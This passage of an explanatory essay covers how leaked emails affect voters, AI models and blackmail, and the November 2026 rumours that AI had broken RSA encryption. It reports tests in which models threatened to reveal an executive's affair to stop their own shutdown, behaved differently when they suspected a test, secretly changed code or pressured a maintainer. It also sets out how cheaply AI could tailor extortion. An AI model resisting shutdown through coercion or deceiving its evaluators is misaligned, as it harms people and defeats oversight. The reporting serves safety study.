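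The Nation's *Here’s Why the #PodestaLeaks Aren’t Having Much Impact* argued during the campaign that people would hear about the emails through partisan media, so the emails would only confirm what they already believed. *#ElectionWatch* (2018), from the disinformation research group DFRLab, argued that an operation that makes one side look bad day after day will almost certainly lose that side some votes, though perhaps only a few. Both could be right, but even a small loss could have mattered, because Trump won the presidency by about 78,000 votes in total across Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. If about 0.3% of voters there had switched, spread in the right way across the three states, Clinton would have won.

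Ordinary surveys can't detect an effect that small. A survey of 4,000 people has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points, five times the size of the effect. Voters were also hearing about the FBI's investigation of Clinton's private email server, which many people probably confused with the leaks. The clearest effects are therefore the resignation and the weeks of news coverage.

### Models that attempted blackmail

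In 2025, Anthropic tested whether an AI model would use compromising emails on its own initiative. The model managed email for an invented company, Summit Bridge, and could send messages without approval. Its goal was to help American industry compete. It learned from the emails that an executive named Kyle Johnson planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Palat, in *Did internet's 'evil AI' stories shape Claude’s blackmail behaviour?*, adds that the instructions told the model to weigh the long-term consequences of its actions.

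Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair unless Johnson cancelled the shutdown. The table gives the 2025 results for the best-known version of the test, in which the company's new goals also conflicted with the model's. The last row gives Anthropic's figure for its own later models.

| Model | Runs with attempted blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 96% |
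| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta (xAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and later Claude models | 0% |

Critics called the scenario contrived. A real inbox contains thousands of dull messages, but the test put messages about the shutdown and the affair close together and left the model few ways other than blackmail to reach its goal. A model trained on many novels might recognise the plot and write what would usually come next. Anthropic acknowledged these problems and said it knew of no such blackmail by a model in real use.

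In the experiment, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in about 55% of runs where it wrote that it thought the situation was real, compared with 6.5% where it wrote that it was probably in a test. One would expect the opposite if the model had only been playing along with an obvious fiction. But what a model writes about its beliefs may not be accurate, and a model that doesn't mention a test may still have recognised one. The experiment is good evidence that models could find and use a secret without being asked, as GPT-4 did with the merger tip in Apollo's simulation, but it doesn't show how often this would happen in an ordinary office.

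A milder form of coercion has since occurred outside the laboratory. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing graphs, rejected code that an AI agent had submitted. According to *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), the agent then tried to make him change his mind by publishing a personal attack on him, which required no private records.

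### Results for newer models

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* attributes the blackmail mainly to the text Claude was first trained on, and Anthropic has said that stories about evil AI systems were part of the problem. Later training should have removed the tendency, but nearly all of Claude 4's safety training used conversations rather than tasks where the model could send emails or use other tools.

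Anthropic first trained a model on examples of good behaviour in similar situations, which reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15% across three tests, including the blackmail test. When the examples also explained the ethical reasoning, the rate fell to 3%. Examples in which a human faced a dilemma and the model gave advice worked just as well with far less data. This is more encouraging than the earlier results because these examples looked nothing like the tests, so the model couldn't simply have learned to recognise the scenarios.

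The perfect scores of later models may overstate how safely they would behave outside a test. Willison quotes Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 4.5, the first model in the series, which says the model often remarked that it was being tested. Anthropic therefore didn't trust its results on the blackmail test and two similar ones to represent what the model would do in a real situation, and chose not to publish them in full.

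Researchers have tried to solve this problem by making a model believe what the tester tells it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a small model to accept any statement placed in a marked part of its instructions. On simple questions, the model treated new false statements as its own knowledge in 86% of answers, up from 9% before. A tester might use this to convince a model that a simulation is real. But early trials in safety tests showed no benefit, because small models often behaved as if they believed the staged scenarios anyway. The method may be more useful for larger models, which are harder to fool.

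There is less evidence about blackmail by other companies' newer models. Lynch and colleagues tested 14 recent models from six companies, but used new simulations designed to find other kinds of misbehaviour. Some models secretly changed code, and others coached people to disclose confidential information. Because the researchers were searching for failures, the results don't show how common such behaviour is, but they suggest that fixing one well-known fault leaves others.

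A model that never blackmails anyone for its own purposes might still help a criminal do so. In the extortion campaign, the criminal told Claude that the work was authorised.

### What AI changes

Before language models, a criminal could either send many people the same threat or study a few of them closely. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that AI lets criminals study many people closely. They tested models on half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Without human help, a model found material suitable for blackmail, including an executive's affair with another employee.

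Searching the whole collection for passwords and similar secrets cost $60 to $100 with the cheapest suitable language models, or about 40 to 67 cents per employee. A conventional search tool cost $1.50 for all employees, but it found about 300 passwords, and nearly a third of its results were wrong. A language model found more than 600, and over 95% of its results were correct.

The Vastaamo case shows why the cost per victim matters. On the figures above, the blackmailer received between 19 and 48 cents for each patient he threatened. Paying someone €15 an hour to spend ten minutes reading each record before writing a personal threat would have cost €2.50 per patient, far more than he received. Reading all 33,000 records would have taken one person nearly three years. If each record has 10,000 tokens, a model that costs $1 per million tokens could read one for a cent and write the threat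 for a fraction of a cent more, for a total of less than $400.

AI can also help a criminal choose whom to threaten. The Vastaamo blackmailer asked every patient for the same amount, whether students or executives. As with the LastPass vaults, a model could help pick out the rich, and the records would show who has most to lose from publication. This might be especially useful to someone with a secret way to decrypt email, because each person threatened learns that the blackmailer has read their mail. Threatening ten rich people would be less likely to expose the break than threatening 30,000 patients. A model could also search a political party's archive for the messages most likely to anger a particular group of voters, so that a leaker would not have to rely on reporters to find them.

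Tailored threats could also be more effective. A blackmailer could mention an email the victim wants kept secret, name the spouse or employer who would receive it, and demand as much as the victim can afford. Nobody has published a measurement of how much more often people pay tailored demands, but at one or two cents per victim, even a small increase would cover the cost.

A model's mistakes would do little to discourage blackmail. Carlini and colleagues point out that if 10% of an attacker's attempts fail because the model hallucinated something, the attacker loses only about 10% of the income. The harm would fall on the people wrongly accused, who would still have to worry about who might believe the accusation.

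AI helps less with collecting the money. The blackmailer still has to contact victims, receive payments and avoid the police, and each victim can refuse to pay. Most of the Vastaamo patients apparently refused, but the publication of their records harmed them anyway.

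## The week of rumours that AI had broken RSA

In late November 2026, a rumour spread that an AI company had broken RSA with 2,048-bit keys, the size that protects much of online banking. Nobody has produced any evidence for it. Part of the talk arose because Anthropic had privately shown cryptographers its theoretical attack on structured lattices, which doesn't affect RSA. Nobody's files became readable that week, but share prices jumped, company boards worried and a German government agency began looking into the claim.

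### The drafts and the first rumours

Alex Thorn, head of research at the cryptocurrency firm Galaxy Digital, dates the first posts spreading the rumours to around 15 November, according to NDTV Profit's *Has AI Lab Cracked 2048-Bit RSA Encryption?* (2026). Those posts were about the cryptography behind cryptocurrencies, and people only mentioned RSA later. On 16 November, Anthropic sent drafts of its lattice results to several of the cryptographers who would soon form CIRG. If Thorn's date is right, those drafts can't have started the rumours, though Anthropic may have briefed other people earlier. Cryptographers also heard about the findings at an invitation-only meeting at MIT that month, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Anthropic’s AI Finds Crack in Quantum-Proof Encryption Standards*.

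Other news made a break of RSA easier to believe. In September, Steve Weis of Anthropic had used Claude and up to 2,048 graphics processors to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit number published as a challenge. By the usual formula for the best known method, factoring a 2,048-bit number takes roughly 35 billion times as much work. Earlier in November, an Anthropic mathematician had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. A proof doesn't make factoring faster, though the subjects sound close, because anyone could already run a factoring method that assumed the hypothesis was true. The Beijing team's improved design for a quantum attack on RSA came out on 23 November, but it needs a machine that nobody has built.

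### 24 to 28 November

On 24 November, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, commented on his blog that he had repeatedly heard about a new factoring algorithm. The next day he wrote that he was "virtually certain" that OpenAI, Anthropic or both had cryptographic "bombshells", but he was much less sure what they were. ASCII.jp's *AIが暗号技術を揺るがす発見？* reports his warning that the story might have changed as people retold it.

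Charles Guillemet of Ledger had heard of breakthroughs in factoring, elliptic curves and the lattice problem Ring-LWE, according to CryptoPotato's *Scott Aaronson Is ‘Virtually Certain’ OpenAI or Anthropic Has Cryptography ‘Bombshells’*. Only the Ring-LWE rumour resembles what Anthropic published.

On 26 November, Thanksgiving Day in the US, the journal Nature ran a story about a possible cryptographic breakthrough. The same day, an app developer, Franz Bruckhoff, posted a rumour that a leading lab had cracked 2,048-bit RSA. He had no evidence, but his version was more specific and alarming than Aaronson's.

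Aaronson then came close to describing the actual result. On Friday 27 November, he said he had "specific information" that the labs would soon release a major breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis, and that it wouldn't put deployed systems in imminent danger. He added that he had also heard rumours of further breaks that would be dangerous if real (Freedom Bunker, *Cryptography’s Biggest Names Assemble Code-Break Response Team As Anthropic Engineer Sparks Frenzy*, 2026).

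On Saturday, the Guardian reported the rumours and noted that no company had confirmed them. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said it had seen no specific information pointing to an immediate, practical threat.

### The review group's website

CIRG's website appeared that weekend with 21 names, a short statement of purpose and an empty entry titled "Forthcoming statement". Weis posted a link to it at about 3:30 a.m. New York time on Sunday 29 November, adding only the group's name. By midday, more than 1.9 million people had viewed the post, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026). Many knew he worked at Anthropic and inferred that the company had broken something.

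Weis replied that CIRG was independent of Anthropic and that he hadn't meant to hint at anything. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a CIRG member, called some of the speculation "flat out wrong" but didn't say which parts. Knodel points out the irony that people took the existence of a group that experts set up to give calm advice about cryptographic advances as proof of a catastrophe.

Bruckhoff repeated his claim on Saturday, and Elon Musk replied on Sunday, "I've heard this from a few people." Musk didn't name a lab or say whether he meant a theorem or a working attack. The people he mentioned may well have been repeating posts that were already circulating, in which case his reply publicised the claim without adding evidence for it.

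### 30 November

On Monday, Reuters reported that Anthropic was planning an announcement about post-quantum encryption. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive whom Anthropic had briefed, had already posted a hash of the main paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. Michael DeBono worked out the title by guessing plausible titles with the help of two AI models, Gemini and Fable. Anyone can hash a guess and check whether it matches the posted hash. Hoskinson could have prevented this by adding a long random number to the title before hashing it.

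The title mentioned quantum algorithms and module lattices, which was good evidence that the paper wasn't about breaking RSA on ordinary computers. But Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, read too much into the title, writing that some of the main forms of post-quantum cryptography were "not really 'post-quantum' at all". Once he had the paper, he added that the computation needed for the attack also grows exponentially with the lattice's rank, so the effect on real encryption might depend strongly on whether someone can reduce that growth. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes the correction.

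Anthropic published its four papers that evening, and CIRG released its assessment the same day.

| Claim | Evidence at the time | What we know now |
|---|---|---|
| An AI company had an unpublished result in cryptography | Aaronson's unnamed sources | True |
| It had an attack on Ring-LWE | Second-hand reports | Partly true, but the attack is theoretical and needs an impossibly large quantum computer |
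| It had a fast way to factor large numbers | Second-hand reports | No evidence |
| It had broken elliptic curves | Second-hand reports | No confirmation |
| It had cracked 2,048-bit RSA | Bruckhoff's and Musk's posts | False, as far as anyone has shown |
| CIRG's launch meant that someone had broken encryption in use | The launch itself | False, since its statement concerned the lattice papers |

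### Anthropic's shares and Bitcoin

Anthropic's shares rose 15.5% on 30 November. These were ordinary shares on the Nasdaq exchange, where the company had listed on 19 November.

| Date | Share price | Events at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November | $83 | First sale to the public |
| 25 November | Just under $74 | Sell-off across the AI industry, and Aaronson's first post |
| 30 November | Up to $107 | Reports of an announcement on encryption |
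| 2 December | $111.78 at the close | The papers had been public for two days |
| 3 December | Up to $123.18 | Eight technology companies backed US guidance on encryption |

The timing suggests that the rumours helped raise Anthropic's share price. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, considers them an especially important factor and thinks that publicity alone may have been enough. But the shares were also recovering from a sell-off that he connects to a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive. If they ended Monday near $107, they must have started the day at about $93, already a quarter above the previous Wednesday's low. On Monday, the public also learned that Anthropic had delayed its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety, as cash.ch's *Anthropic auf Rekordhoch* reports.

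Anthropic's share price held steady on Tuesday, when investors knew the company hadn't broken RSA, and then reached a record. If they had mainly been betting that it had, the price should have fallen. Perhaps they took the papers as a sign of how capable Claude was. J.P. Morgan also expected the company to join the Nasdaq-100 index, which would make index funds buy its shares.

Bitcoin fell about 11% to around $52,000 on 3 December, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic Stock Surges Nearly 9%, Reaches New All-Time High Amid AI Security Concerns*, which attributes the fall to fears about AI. The RSA rumour is an unlikely cause, because it had peaked four days earlier and Bitcoin uses elliptic curves, not RSA or lattices. The day before the fall, US agencies had issued guidance that Filippo Valsorda read as a hint about elliptic curves. Concern over that guidance fits the timing better, but nobody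 has shown that it caused the fall, and Bitcoin's price often moves sharply for other reasons.

### Governments

Germany's cybersecurity agency was examining the RSA claim by 30 November, according to BriefTea's *Musk fuels claim AI lab cracked RSA-2048 encryption*. Hours before Anthropic released the papers, two Democratic members of the House of Representatives, James Walkinshaw and Bennie Thompson, asked the Republican chairman of the Homeland Security Committee to arrange a classified briefing. They wanted to hear from Anthropic, OpenAI, NIST and the intelligence and cybersecurity agencies about whether AI could break encryption. Their request isn't evidence that they knew of a break.

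Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to keep moving to post-quantum encryption and to build in crypto-agility, MeriTalk reports. The US National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA called for a faster move. Their statement of 2 December was less reassuring than CIRG's, because they mentioned discoveries affecting some systems in use without naming the systems. Officials may have had good reasons to keep the details secret, but their silence left people guessing again.

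### Harm without a break

People who believe that encryption has failed may rush to change things that work. Business Today's *Elon Musk says AI might have cracked RSA 2048 encryption* lists ten precautions that Bruckhoff recommended because of the rumour. Some were sensible anyway, such as using hybrid post-quantum encryption. But he also advised administrators to switch from RSA to elliptic-curve keys for remote logins. The Caltech team estimates that a quantum computer would need only about a quarter as many atoms to break elliptic-curve keys as to break RSA, so the switch could make those logins less secure in the long run. He told people to be wary of software updates signed with RSA, too. Anyone who skipped an update for that reason would be exposed to known flaws that criminals can exploit today.

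A manager who hears that AI has broken post-quantum encryption might make the opposite mistake, cancelling the move to ML-KEM and continuing to use elliptic curves alone. Breaking elliptic curves would take a far smaller quantum computer than the new lattice attack needs, which is why CIRG argued against postponing the transition.

The rumours' effect on trust is hard to measure. The Tech Portal reported that experts told CNN the lack of information had caused undue panic online and in boardrooms. Some people may conclude that encrypting anything is pointless, and others may ignore the next warning even if it is real.

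Anyone who learns the truth first can also profit. Suppose Bitcoin falls 11% because of a false rumour and later recovers. A trader who knows the rumour is false and buys $1 million of Bitcoin at the bottom makes about $124,000. The person who started the rumour could make $110,000 without any inside knowledge by selling $1 million of Bitcoin short beforehand. There is no public evidence that anyone did this in November, or that anyone who had seen Anthropic's drafts traded on them.

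### Two weeks of silence

Anthropic gave drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing. The release came two weeks after the drafts of 16 November. When journalists asked about the rumours, the company declined to comment or didn't respond. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had a copy, said publicly on Monday that he didn't think Bitcoin or Ethereum was affected. The next day he asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left it to "random folks like me" to reassure people, according to The Block.

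Others were angrier with the people who spread the story. In *Cryptopocalypse*, Recht (2026) called this "irresponsible rumor mongering" and argued that even a real quantum computer wouldn't be frightening any time soon. Knodel thought that everyone should have waited for the papers and that hype about AI makes responsible communication harder.

There was a good case for outside review. Nobody can run the lattice attack, so Matthew Green's warning about AI results that only look real applied here. Reviewers also had to estimate separately what resources the attack would need against ML-KEM. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that they used AI models to optimise the attack and make this estimate. If Anthropic had published on 16 November, the public would have learned of a fast quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM without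 an independent estimate of the danger.

But Anthropic could have announced that the work didn't threaten any system in use while continuing the review. Aaronson had said almost exactly that on 27 November. If a company denies every false rumour, its silence about a true one confirms it, which would matter a great deal if Anthropic ever found a practical break of RSA. But it was about to publish everything anyway, so a one-sentence denial over the weekend would have revealed little and might have prevented much of the panic.

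### Google's hidden circuit

In March, Google had handled a similar problem differently, by publishing a zero-knowledge proof of its quantum attack on elliptic curves and keeping the circuit secret. According to *The Proof They Couldn't Publish*, Aaronson noted that nobody had announced a mathematical result this way before. He compared the decision to one by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who worked out in 1940 how much uranium a bomb would need and didn't publish the answer.

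The value of Google's method depends on how long it takes others to work out the details. In this case, it took only months for entrants in the ecdsa.fail contest to produce better circuits. Anthropic published its attack in full after a delay. It had less reason to withhold details because nobody could use the attack.

A zero-knowledge proof wouldn't have calmed people in November, because it can prove that a company has a certain circuit but not that the company has no way to break RSA. A lab that could break RSA could easily have proved it. RSA-2048, like RSA-896, is also the name of a published challenge number, and the lab could have published the number's two prime factors. Anyone could have checked them by multiplying them in a fraction of a second, without learning how the lab had found them. Nobody has made the factors of either number public. A lab with a secret break might have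 kept quiet, but the people spreading the rumour had no comparable evidence.

### CIRG's recommendations

CIRG's members come from universities and companies in the US, Europe and Asia, and serve in a personal capacity. Several work in the cryptocurrency industry. Mediasat's *Cryptographers form a group to help respond if internet encryption is broken* (2026) points out that the site doesn't explain how the group will choose cases or whether it has any formal authority. The group's influence therefore depends on its members' reputations.

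CIRG advises users to keep moving to post-quantum encryption and to choose the highest security level that each application can support. It also encourages hybrid schemes and crypto-agility. It wants NIST and other standards bodies to prioritise more public-key schemes built on different kinds of mathematics, even if they are less efficient. Alternatives would then be ready if ML-KEM failed.

The group asks AI companies to work with cryptographers and to share what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Reporting only the successes would give a distorted picture. If a company spent $10 million attacking ML-KEM and found nothing, that would be useful evidence of ML-KEM's strength, but a failure after $1,000 would mean very little. Without such reports, outsiders can't tell whether a company tried hard, tried briefly or never tried.

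Chris Peikert, one of the members, had made a similar argument on 20 November, before most of the panic. He also wanted academic cryptographers to have access to the strongest models. In Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*, he warns that uncertainty about what AI can do against widely used schemes "does real damage" and could push people away from sound ones. Regular reports might have made the RSA rumour less believable, though a company could leave out its most dangerous result.

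### Rules for a practical break

No public rule seems to cover what an AI company must do if its model finds a practical attack on RSA. The US Vulnerabilities Equities Process covers flaws that government agencies hold, and doesn't require private companies to report theirs. Bruckhoff suggested that secrecy laws might explain the labs' silence, but he offered no evidence that anyone had used them. Bill Wright of the data-storage company Everpure told MeriTalk that the government needs a formal process for evaluating, disclosing and responding to weaknesses that AI finds.

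An AI company that finds a software flaw can tell one vendor and wait for a patch. If it broke RSA, it would have to tell enough people to start the repairs, and any of them might leak the secret or use it. In November, word of an attack that nobody could run got out before Anthropic was ready to publish it. Browser makers could stop using RSA fairly quickly, but banks, governments and makers of industrial equipment would need much longer. Peikert told Metz in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that an attack that ran on existing machines would be "very, very serious".
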